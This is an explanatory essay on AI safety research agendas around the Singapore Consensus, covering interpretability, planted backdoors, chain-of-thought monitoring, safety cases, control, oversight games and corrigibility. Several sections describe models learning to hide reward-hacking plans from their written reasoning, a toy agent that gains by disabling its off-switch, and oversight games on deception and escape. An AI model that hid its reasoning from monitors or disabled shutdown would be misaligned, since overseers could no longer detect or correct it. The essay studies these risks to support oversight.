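Two models can pass the same test for different reasons. One may refuse to help a poisoner because it detects the danger, and the other because it has learned to refuse questions containing the word "poison". **Mechanistic interpretability**, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle tell them apart before someone rewords the question. It might also reveal whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or merely stopped including it in its answers.

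The Consensus includes several related lines of work:

- **Explainability** traces an answer to particular features of the input. This could help to decide who was responsible for an error, but current tools are often unreliable.
- **Training data attribution** traces behaviour to particular training examples, which developers could then remove.
- **Research on goals** asks what a system is trying to achieve, if anything. Researchers cannot observe goals directly, and a model's behaviour is only sometimes consistent with a coherent set of principles.

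By 2026, some frontier developers were using interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, as when Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested. They also used it to monitor models' internal activity during deployment for signs of trouble that might not appear in the output.

The main doubt about mechanistic techniques is whether they beat simpler ones. Researchers can learn a lot from black-box methods, such as questioning a model in many different ways, and from simple ways of looking inside it, such as training a small classifier on its internal activity. The 2025 Consensus said that mechanistic techniques "uniquely" allow people to assess a model's internal cognition, although it also listed beating black-box methods as a goal still to reach. The 2026 edition instead describes the techniques' unique, practical value as unclear, and says the field's principal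 goal is to find out whether they have any advantage.

The 2026 edition also describes an approach borrowed from psychology: studying whether a model has a stable "persona", so that it behaves consistently across situations. This could help predict how far good behaviour will extend to new settings, but according to the edition it is unlikely to support very strong assurances.

### Models with planted faults

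Researchers can compare such methods by testing them on models with known faults, called **model organisms** after the laboratory mice in which medical researchers induce a disease to study treatments. For example, they can train a model with a hidden "backdoor", so that it behaves well until its input contains a particular trigger. They then see whether people who do not know the trigger can find the fault using the methods being tested. Outsiders can also build such models to check a company's internal safety methods. The Consensus cites a survey that found too little research of this kind.

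Model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults, let researchers measure how often a method misses a fault. A clean result on an ordinary model cannot show this. Suppose a method finds 18 of 20 planted faults, or 90%, and never raises a false alarm. A developer applies it to 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious fault. At that rate, the method catches 90 of the faulty models and clears the other 10, along with the 900 sound ones. A cleared model has about a 1.1% chance of being faulty, down from 10%.

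That figure holds only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the method catches only 30% of natural faults, it clears 70 faulty models, and a cleared model has about a 7.2% chance of being faulty, so the check accomplishes much less than the laboratory result suggested. Researchers can narrow this gap by planting faults in more varied and realistic ways, but they cannot sample from faults that nobody has discovered.

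### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this a boon for safety researchers, who can read it for signs of deception or cheating. Its usefulness depends on whether it is legible to people and **faithful**, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer.

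Researchers can test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a clue it should not use, such as a series of earlier questions whose correct answer was always "B". If the model switches to "B" but writes a logical argument that never mentions the pattern, the argument leaves out a real cause of the answer. The Consensus reports that language models have done this.

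Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. A written plan to cheat gives overseers strong evidence, but a model may still have cheated even if its reasoning looks innocent.

Training can make this worse. According to the Consensus, when OpenAI tried to train the model that had written "let's hack" to stop making such plans, the model learned to disguise them instead. The 2026 edition also cites Baker and colleagues (2025) on the danger that pressure on a model's reasoning can teach it to write misleading reasoning.

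Suppose honest work on a hard task earns an average reward of 6 and cheating earns 10, but the developer subtracts 5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 |
| Cheating and mentioning it | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Cheating without mentioning it | 10 |

As intended, the penalty makes open cheating earn less reward than honest work. But silent cheating earns the most, so training favours it if the model ever happens to try it, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

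In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (all figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, as quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

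If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have changed roughly as follows.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Total hacking rose by about a quarter, and silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Yet hacking would have appeared to fall modestly to someone who relied on the reasoning, and steeply to someone who only counted suspicious words.

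Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning removed from view. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

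That policy may not be enough by itself. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests whether pressure on a model's final output can also affect its reasoning and, as its title indicates, finds that it can. In one experiment, a model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, and lost reward for using the word "detector" in its final output. The experiment checked whether the word also became rarer in the reasoning, which carried no penalty. Google's comparison run suggests that the effect on reasoning need not be large, at least for mentions of hacking.

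In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Frontier models generally did poorly. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate concealment, because a model that cannot control its reasoning when asked to will probably also struggle to keep a plan out of that reasoning.

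Cheng points to Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception. It scored higher on this ability than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. Low scores also offer little protection against the problem in Google's run, where training changed the reasoning whether or not the model could have changed it on request.

### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough on its own for a powerful model, so a developer needs a way to combine them. A **safety case** starts with a claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe to release", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The Consensus says it should cover the system's whole life cycle and all of its safeguards, including how they interact with the outside world. Part of a safety case for the pharmacy chatbot might look like this.

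| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers rarely get a bad answer | 3,000 random questions without a failure | Customers may start asking different questions |
| Attackers will find it hard to get one | A red team failed for two weeks | A better team might succeed |
| The filter blocks every stated overdose | A proof | The chatbot may not state the dose in milligrams |
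| The model has no hidden backdoor | A check that found 18 of 20 planted ones | A real backdoor may be harder to find |

Writing the argument out this way shows critics which parts they can challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, in which assessors estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence and work up to the main claim. They also list **defeaters**, specific doubts that would undermine the argument, and decide which to resolve first.

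Small doubts add up quickly. If a conclusion requires ten claims to be true, and assessors are 95% confident in each, their confidence in all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or 60%,

if the claims are independent. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. A long argument made of convincing steps can therefore support only a weak conclusion.

AI companies have begun to publish documents of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models as of summer 2025 and concluded that the risk of their misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and a review by METR.

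The August 2026 report from Anthropic has a more elaborate structure. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The first claim is close to an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a system could not cause the harm in question. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their chains of thought, and at disguising their actions.

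Much of the case therefore depends on the quality of the written reasoning. The commentary notes that Anthropic also disclosed having exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, which the blogger describes in a heading as "quite a lot". This weakens an argument that depends on the reasoning being informative, though it doesn't show that the models learned to hide anything. Google's result suggests that the weakness is more than theoretical.

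Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. They are based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. The second argument resembles the logic of model organisms, and Anthropic concludes from it only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The four arguments support each other less if they all assume that Anthropic would have noticed the signs.

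Anthropic's record on noticing incidents is mixed, since its first search for the cybersecurity incidents missed one of the four. It then ran a wider search, scanning for transcripts with signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million it found. This was probably the only practical way to read so many, but the evidence about Claude's conduct therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement.

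A safety case can also omit an important danger. In its safety case, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers, and argues that this threat modelling is sufficient. The blogger objects that a company will have answers to the dangers it has listed, so those answers are weak evidence of how it would handle an unexpected one. A fairer test would use dangers the company had not prepared for, and outside reviewers could suggest some.

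## The 2025 agenda on control and monitoring after deployment

Tests and proofs before release miss some failures, so someone has to watch a system in use and step in when it goes wrong. The Consensus covers this work in its third area, control, which includes tools for single systems, ways to monitor AI across society, and one paragraph on society's resilience to harm.

Control works as a loop. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls the three steps sensing, decision-making and intervention, and describes how each can fail. A thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless, however powerful the heater. An AI company has the same weakness if its staff can suspend an account within a minute but read the alerts only once a week.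 The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a heater powerful enough to warm a room may still leave it cold if it never runs at full power.

### Ashby's law and human oversight

The Consensus cites Ashby's law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. It takes the law to mean that nobody can guarantee a system's safety unless its controller is, in general, at least as complex as the system. Human operators have limited speed, expertise and attention, so the Consensus expects natural limits on what they could control even in principle, even with help from AI.

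Ashby's own law is narrower. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents it as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks the row, the regulator responds by picking the column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. For nine disturbances and three responses, the minimum is three, and holding the outcome constant would take at least nine responses. The limit depends on the number of disturbances and responses, and Ashby described the size of the system as "in itself, irrelevant".

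Ashby's count of responses depends on the rule that no outcome repeats within a column. Suppose an AI agent can take 1,000 kinds of action, of which 50 are harmful, and its overseer can only allow an action or stop it. If stopping always has the same harmless result, the "stop" column contains that result 1,000 times, so the rule no longer holds and two responses are enough to prevent every harm. The overseer still has to recognise the 50 harmful actions, which may take a lot of expertise, but Ashby's count doesn't measure that difficulty.

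Heylighen and Joslyn make a similar point in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), on the Principia Cybernetica Web. They reject the popular version of the law, which says a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, because a system can absorb some disturbances without responding. Their example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in complex surroundings just by speeding up or slowing down its random movements. In *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991), Dewhurst calls requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers miss options.

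Ashby gives better support for the worry about human speed. Another form of the law states that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of the book's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits of information a day. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter:

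10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day.

That is less than 6% of the 10 million bits needed to follow everything. A person trying to read everything that thousands of AI agents do can likewise follow only a small fraction of it.

Ashby also described ways around this problem. The general may discover that the enemy moves only by road, which leaves far fewer possibilities to track. If the same disturbances recur, someone can build a machine to deal with them. Chin and colleagues add the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to control a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment.

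The law therefore supports the conclusion that people cannot check every action of a fast system one at a time, but it does not show that they cannot control a system more complex than they are. The Consensus leaves open how to define the measures that its version of the law would need.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents in companies, cites practitioners who want machines to absorb the variety while humans set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. This is sensible, but it leaves people dependent on those machines. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that tools for monitoring and explaining AI can become new "black boxes", which makes it harder to judge whether the control is working.

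### Monitoring users

A company can look for customers trying to misuse its AI service. Malicious users can spread their work over several accounts or disguise their requests. Researchers who test a model's safeguards may look like attackers, and blocking them would make the model less safe. The Consensus therefore calls for methods that identify risky behaviour efficiently and raise few false alarms.

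False alarms matter so much because malicious users are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours.

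Catching more of the malicious users hardly changes this. Even if the detector caught all 100, just under 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flags would be correct. Adding a second check could achieve almost as much. If it also caught 90% and wrongly flagged 1%, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, both would flag 81 malicious users and about 100 others. But the errors will probably not be independent, because a security researcher whose questions trigger one detector is likely to trigger the next.

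How a company should respond to a flag depends on these odds. Closing every flagged account would punish 9,999 innocent people to stop 90 malicious ones. Sending the flagged conversations through a slower, more thorough filter would harm the innocent users much less.

User monitoring has had some success. Anthropic reported detecting and blocking an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with Claude, though a single case does not show how many attempts went unnoticed.

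### Monitoring and interrupting a system

A company can also monitor the system itself by checking its inputs, outputs, chain of thought or internal activity. The monitor might be an event log, an anomaly detector or a filter like the one that checks the pharmacy chatbot's doses. A log would help the pharmacist find customers who had received a dangerous answer. An anomaly detector might flag that the chatbot had started discussing a drug the pharmacy does not sell. Checking every answer takes time and computing power, so the Consensus calls for monitors that are efficient as well as accurate.

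**Modular design** could make monitoring easier. Engineers would split a system into parts that each do a narrow job and have no direct information about one another. In a travel assistant, one part might search for flights, another choose one and a third pay for it. A monitor could read the messages between them, and no single part would have enough information about the whole operation to plan a way around oversight. The Consensus notes that researchers have done few experiments on how controllable such systems are. Malicious users also split harmful projects into steps that look harmless. In the same way, a monitor that checked each module separately could miss what the modules were doing together, so the system would still need to be monitored as a whole.

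**Off-switches** limit harm but do not reverse it. Suppose an agent has sent 40 of 100 payments when its operator notices that the amounts are wrong. The switch prevents the other 60, but someone still has to recover the first 40. Google Cloud has recommended grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can undo each group together. This works for edits to a file, but not for an email that someone has already read. The switch also has to be protected from the agent. In a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, IMDA recommended running off-switches on separate infrastructure that the agent could not tamper with.

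**Override protocols** replace a harmful system or output with a safe one, often by having a person make the important decisions. According to the Consensus, the main problem is balancing safety with efficiency. For example, if an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a careful review of each takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take about 67 hours, or more than eight people working eight-hour days. A single reviewer working eight hours would have about 14 seconds per action.

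*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of human control, and one likely to turn into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. If only 150 of the 2,000 actions were irreversible, one person could review those properly in five hours, provided the right 150 had been identified. More time may not be enough, however. *Data Governance* also cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

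The Consensus calls for a numerical measure of how far a system is under "meaningful human control". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions for such control, but no numerical measure. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who is officially responsible for an agent but can neither understand nor influence it does not meet the second condition.

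### Hardware that attests what it is running

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are tools built into computing equipment that help establish who is running what, where and on how many chips. In a typical design, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key it holds. An inspector can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved software. Similar tools could block jobs that fail an authentication check.

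The Consensus suggests that such mechanisms could help verify international agreements. For instance, two countries that agreed to limit their largest training runs might check each other's data centres without seeing the models inside. But the signature covers only the chips that produce it. A country could report honestly on 90,000 chips and train a forbidden model on 10,000 undeclared ones. A fingerprint also identifies a program without showing that it is safe.

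Some of the components existed by 2026, including confidential computing, which can keep data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. It is designed to prevent a data centre's operator from learning what a customer is running unless the customer chooses to share an attestation. Google proposed running AI agents that handle sensitive data in such protected environments. In July 2026, researchers still had to make the mechanisms efficient and integrate them into computing infrastructure. The Consensus had identified much the same engineering work as the main barrier a year earlier.

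### Overseeing stronger systems

The methods described so far assume that overseers can recognise bad behaviour. **Scalable oversight** is research on how less capable overseers, whether people or AI systems, could supervise more capable AI systems. The overseer might get extra computing power, or two strong systems might argue opposite sides of a question while the overseer judges. The Consensus warns that these techniques may not scale to superhuman systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that human-AI teams have answered questions better than people or models working alone, but that other researchers have found that the benefits depend heavily on the task.

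Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such oversight would succeed. The Consensus recommends this kind of research, and three of the paper's four authors contributed to the Consensus. They had language models play four simplified games in which one model acted as overseer and the other tried to defeat oversight. They rated the models' skill in each role with the Elo system used in chess and related those ratings to the models' general ability. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten times as often as the opponent.

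| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the deceiver in a group | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in debate, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. In three of the four games, extra general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the other side, which is encouraging, but in the code game it helped the other side more.

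These estimates already assume the best arrangement of **nested oversight**, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Adding steps does not always help. Suppose direct oversight of a very strong system has a 30% chance of success. Putting one model in between creates two easier steps, both of which must succeed. If each has a 60% chance, the overall chance rises to 36%, but if each has only a 50% chance, it falls to 25%. Engels and colleagues found that more steps tend to help when the game favours the overseer, and that a single step appears best when it favours the other side.

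Even a fairly low failure rate adds up if developers have to repeat the process for every new generation of AI. The paper calculates a "half-life" of control, assuming that any failure would be permanent. If each round fails 10% of the time, the chance of having avoided failure drops to one half after

log 0.5 / log 0.9 ≈ 6.6 rounds.

With a new generation every six months, that is a little over three years. At a 1% failure rate, it would be about 34 years.

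The study provides a useful method for comparing oversight arrangements and some evidence that they differ a lot. Its percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the games were simple and the models deceived on the researchers' instructions. The researchers also tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains, in which real errors might depend on one another.

By 2026, leading AI companies were using AI systems to oversee other AI systems throughout their organisations, including in safety evaluations, without waiting for better measurements. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review millions of transcripts for signs of unauthorised internet access. Nobody had verified that the overseeing models were themselves aligned, so any argument that relies on their judgement is incomplete.

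### Shutdown, containment and Scientist AI

Researchers also study safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them. **Corrigibility** research aims to remove the incentive to do so, by designing systems that let an authorised user shut them down or change their goals.

It is hard to design an agent that neither resists being switched off nor seeks it. Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first, which has a 20% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it disables the switch and loses 1 point for doing so, it scores 9. If the designer also awards 10 points for being switched off, the agent scores 10 by leaving the switch alone, so it has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one. If the designer awards 12 points instead, the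 agent scores more by getting itself switched off.

The argument applies most clearly to an agent that consistently maximises a score, and today's models are not that consistent. The Consensus calls for theory and experiments on how highly agentic systems behave in such situations. It also raises the question of whether systems that modify themselves would keep their original goals, since a corrigible system might not stay corrigible.

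**Containment** aims to stop a risky system from leaving a secure environment and to prevent thieves from stealing it. The Consensus predicts that this will become harder as agents gain access to the internet. Anthropic's incidents with misconfigured tests show that containment can fail even when the model does nothing ingenious.

Yoshua Bengio's proposed **Scientist AI** would act as a guardrail for other systems. It would be non-agentic, answering questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action violated any plausible interpretation of the safety specification, and would reject the action if that probability was too high.

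The word "any" makes the guardrail cautious. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old photos. The instruction probably means "delete what I no longer open", in which case the chance that deletion is a violation is 1%. It might instead mean "delete only what I can download again", and the chance is then 60%. If the first reading is 90% likely, the average risk is

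0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

A guardrail that used the average and rejected anything above 10% would let the agent delete the photos. One that applied the same limit to every plausible reading would prevent the deletion, but it would also block many actions the user wanted, especially if it counted far-fetched readings as plausible.

According to the Consensus, some versions of the guardrail could identify unsafe actions with guaranteed numerical limits on their errors. These guarantees would depend on how accurately the Scientist AI modeled the world, as with the proofs in the development area. The guardrail would also need to assess an agent's actions together, since a harmful plan may consist of acceptable steps. Still, judging a proposed action is a narrower task than carrying out a project, and a system that only makes estimates has fewer ways to cause harm itself.

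### Monitoring the wider ecosystem

A company can monitor its own service, but it cannot monitor an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The Consensus therefore calls for ways to track AI across society. Some are statistical, such as collecting data on how people use AI systems while protecting their privacy. Others are meant to identify where a particular image, model or action came from.

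**Data provenance** covers classifiers that recognise AI-generated content, watermarks hidden in it, and attached information about its origin. People can remove watermarks and other labels, but the Consensus says these techniques can still help, just as fingerprinting helps the police even though burglars can wear gloves.

Watermarks are better at identifying AI-generated content than at confirming that content is authentic. Suppose that half of 1,000 images come from AI, and that 60% of the AI images carry a watermark that is still readable. The 300 marked images are all AI-generated, but so are 200 of the 700 unmarked ones. Anyone who took the lack of a watermark as proof of authenticity would be wrong about 29% of the time. By 2026, the largest obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards and build them into their products.

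**Model provenance** helps trace a harmful model back to its source. A developer can train a model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, or hide a pattern in its parameters. Investigators can check for the distinctive answer just by querying the model, but they need a copy of the parameters to find the hidden pattern. Researchers are still studying how well such marks survive fine-tuning. Some also try to infer which model another was derived from without relying on deliberate marks.

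**Agent authentication** has moved further from research into use. A website that receives a booking from an AI agent may need to know which agent sent it, who authorised it and how much it may spend. In 2025, the Consensus identified developing and standardising protocols for this as the main challenge. By mid-2026, several companies had working systems:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests to websites cryptographically, so that a site could distinguish them from an impersonator's.
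- Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, verified requests from signed agents using part of the same technical standard.
- Google Cloud gave agents their own identities and tied their credentials to the environment in which they ran, so that another agent could not reuse stolen ones.
- Alibaba Cloud offered a service to manage agents' identities and their access to other companies' tools.

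Common rules were less advanced. Standards bodies in the US and China had begun work on agent identity, but some popular agents still ignored the files in which websites state what automated visitors may do. A signature also shows only where a request came from, so an agent that has followed instructions planted in an email can put a valid signature on a fraudulent payment.

**Compute tracking** follows where AI chips go, including through illegal trade. It would help with undeclared chips that hardware attestation cannot detect. **Logging** records what systems do so investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. If one company's agent hires another company's agent to make a payment and the money disappears, investigators will need logs and a way to match the entries. The logs also need protection because they can contain users' private information.

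The Consensus presents logging serious incidents as an area of mutual interest, along with research on whether developers' risk-management frameworks work. Getting rival countries to share incident records is a separate problem, and outsiders can study the frameworks only as far as companies disclose what they do.

### Societal resilience in the 2025 text

The Consensus ends with one paragraph on societal resilience, which became a fourth area in 2026. It warns that future disruption from AI may come as a cascade of different harms across society rather than as separate, clearly defined incidents. It calls for research on how to strengthen economic, biological and information security infrastructure, and on how institutions and norms could adapt as AI systems come to act as autonomous entities and perhaps gain recognition as such. Those involved in an incident will also need to coordinate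 quickly to detect it, respond and recover.

These measures can help where the rest of the control area cannot. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is better prepared for a cyberattack whether the attacker used a monitored service, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control. An off-switch might stop the system that caused the disruption, but restoring the food supply would take other measures.

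The passage is much less specific than the pages before it. It gives no example of a defence that has worked and no way to measure resilience. A funder would learn that hospitals, banks and laboratories need better protection, but not which to protect first or what kind of research would help.

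## Reception from May 2025 to spring 2026

The Singapore Consensus came with no funding, so it could matter only if funders, governments or researchers took it up. In its first year it received favorable press coverage and praise from people who had helped write it. There is little public evidence that it changed what anyone outside the Singapore process funded or studied.

### First reactions

Singapore's officials made the largest claims. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, two IMDA officials wrote that the Consensus was "not merely a list of ideas". They presented it as a common language for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and said it gave "operational clarity" to the OECD's AI Principles, which are broad commitments to values such as transparency and accountability. The claim of operational clarity is generous, because a company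 that wants to be transparent will find a list of unsolved problems in explaining a model's answers, but no instructions. The article carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the officials' own, so it is not an endorsement by the OECD.

The trade press mostly published summaries. On the day of publication, MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025) condensed the official statement for lawyers. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* covered all three research areas and reported that the focus was less on new models than on oversight. It also noted that the writers had deliberately left out political questions.

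Davies, writing for Euronews, covered the Consensus as a political story about recovering from the Paris summit. Max Tegmark told her that companies had come to Singapore to share their safety concerns without having to share their "secret sauce". Governments had a similar interest, he said, because they "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". A pull quote on the same page credits that line to Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, apparently by mistake. Xue called the text "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" at a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

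The American and Chinese academics who praised the document both sat on its planning committee, so they were praising their own work. Their shared praise was still worth reporting three months after the Paris summit, but neither Davies nor The Decoder quoted a researcher who had stayed away from the meeting. Reaction from China also came from participants and their institutions. Apart from Xue's comment, Tsinghua's security studies centre posted a notice about its own fellow's role in the meeting.

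### The missing ranking

Singapore AISI described a key goal of the meeting as "identifying and prioritising" research areas, but the Consensus does not rank the areas it identifies.

It is reasonable to leave the list unranked, because funders differ in what they can do and a single order would suit few of them. A government, for example, can pay for secure data centres that a university department can't afford. An unranked list also gives some protection to unfashionable work. But without any guidance, money tends to go to whatever is already prominent, and one group of researchers had recently tried to provide that guidance.

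O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. (The lead author, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is not the O'Brien behind *Deep Ignorance*.) None of the survey's eight authors contributed to the Consensus. They cite it among several "high-quality descriptive overviews" of the field and observe that none of them includes an explicit ranking. This mild criticism is one of the few published comments from outside the process.

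The survey asked about two things, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance**: whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability**: whether an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Each area's score is the product of its two averages, with a maximum of 25. Respondents answered only for the categories they knew about. They did so between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, before the Singapore meeting, so the Consensus cannot have influenced them. The survey took its list of areas mainly from a 2024 overview, though, which the Consensus also lists among its sources.

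| Survey's top ten areas | Importance × tractability | People rating importance | Closest match in the Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what models can do as they grow | 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25 | 3 | Forecasting, under risk assessment |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 × 4.33 = 20.22 | 3 | Dangerous capabilities |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 × 4.25 = 20.19 | 4 | Loss of control |
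| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.70 | 9 | System monitoring, under control |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13 | 4 | Dangerous capabilities |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 × 4.25 = 18.59 | 16 | Dangerous capabilities |
| Measuring how several agents interact | 4.43 × 4.14 = 18.35 | 7 | No section of its own |
| Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 × 4.00 = 18.29 | 7 | No section of its own |
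| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 × 4.25 = 18.06 | 4 | Risk assessment |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 × 4.00 = 18.00 | 4 | Specification |

Almost everything near the top of the survey also appears in the Consensus. The partial exception is interaction between multiple agents, which the Consensus mentions when it discusses robustness but does not treat as a separate topic.

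Six of the survey's top ten areas belong under risk assessment, and none come from the part of the Consensus on designing and building safer systems. Respondents agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and least about how to implement safety mechanisms. The Consensus does not indicate this difference in agreement.

### How far to trust the survey

Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, about 10%. They made 546 assessments, or about five for each of the 105 areas, but these were spread unevenly. Twenty-nine areas had too few answers to rank, and in six of the top ten only three or four people rated importance. One more answer could therefore change the order at the top. Three people rated the importance of the first-placed area, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had answered "neutral", its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its score to 19.13, moving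 it into a tie for fourth.

The sample may also lean towards certain subjects. The researchers began by inviting first authors of papers that exemplified each area, so people rated the fields they worked in, and those who have spent years on a problem are likely to think it important. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check how much this affected the ratings. The published list of 15 "most promising" areas also doesn't fully follow its own rule, which required an average of at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability.

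O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and ask readers to treat the results as directional. The broad preference for evaluation and monitoring is more believable than any single area's rank, because it appears across many areas, including those with the most respondents. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden capabilities, and 14 or 15 rated general research on how to evaluate models, which ranked fourteenth.

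The choice of questions matters even more than the sample. A foundation and a finance ministry could accept every rating in the survey and still fund different work. Access control, meaning restrictions on who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Its total of about 13 puts it well below the top 15. Yet the survey recommends that governments consider larger, longer programmes for this kind of work, because $10 million over two years would achieve little.

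The definition of severe harm has a similar effect. In February 2026, Singapore's digital minister told a panel that almost every policymaker she met was "very, very upset" about harmful AI-generated images, often of women and children (Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Few such cases would come near 100 deaths or $10 billion, so they will tend to rank low in a survey with that threshold. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction would set the threshold far higher and drop much of the Consensus. To rank the problems, the Singapore participants would first have had to agree on which harms count most, and they probably would not have agreed.

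The Singapore Consensus could still have included more than one ranking. A table with separate scores for mass-casualty risks, harms already under way and commercial reliability would have shown funders which research to support given their aims. O'Brien and colleagues showed with only 53 respondents that a first attempt is feasible. Getting enough answers for each area would have been harder, but the more than 100 specialists already gathered would have been a good start.

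### Technical work without policy

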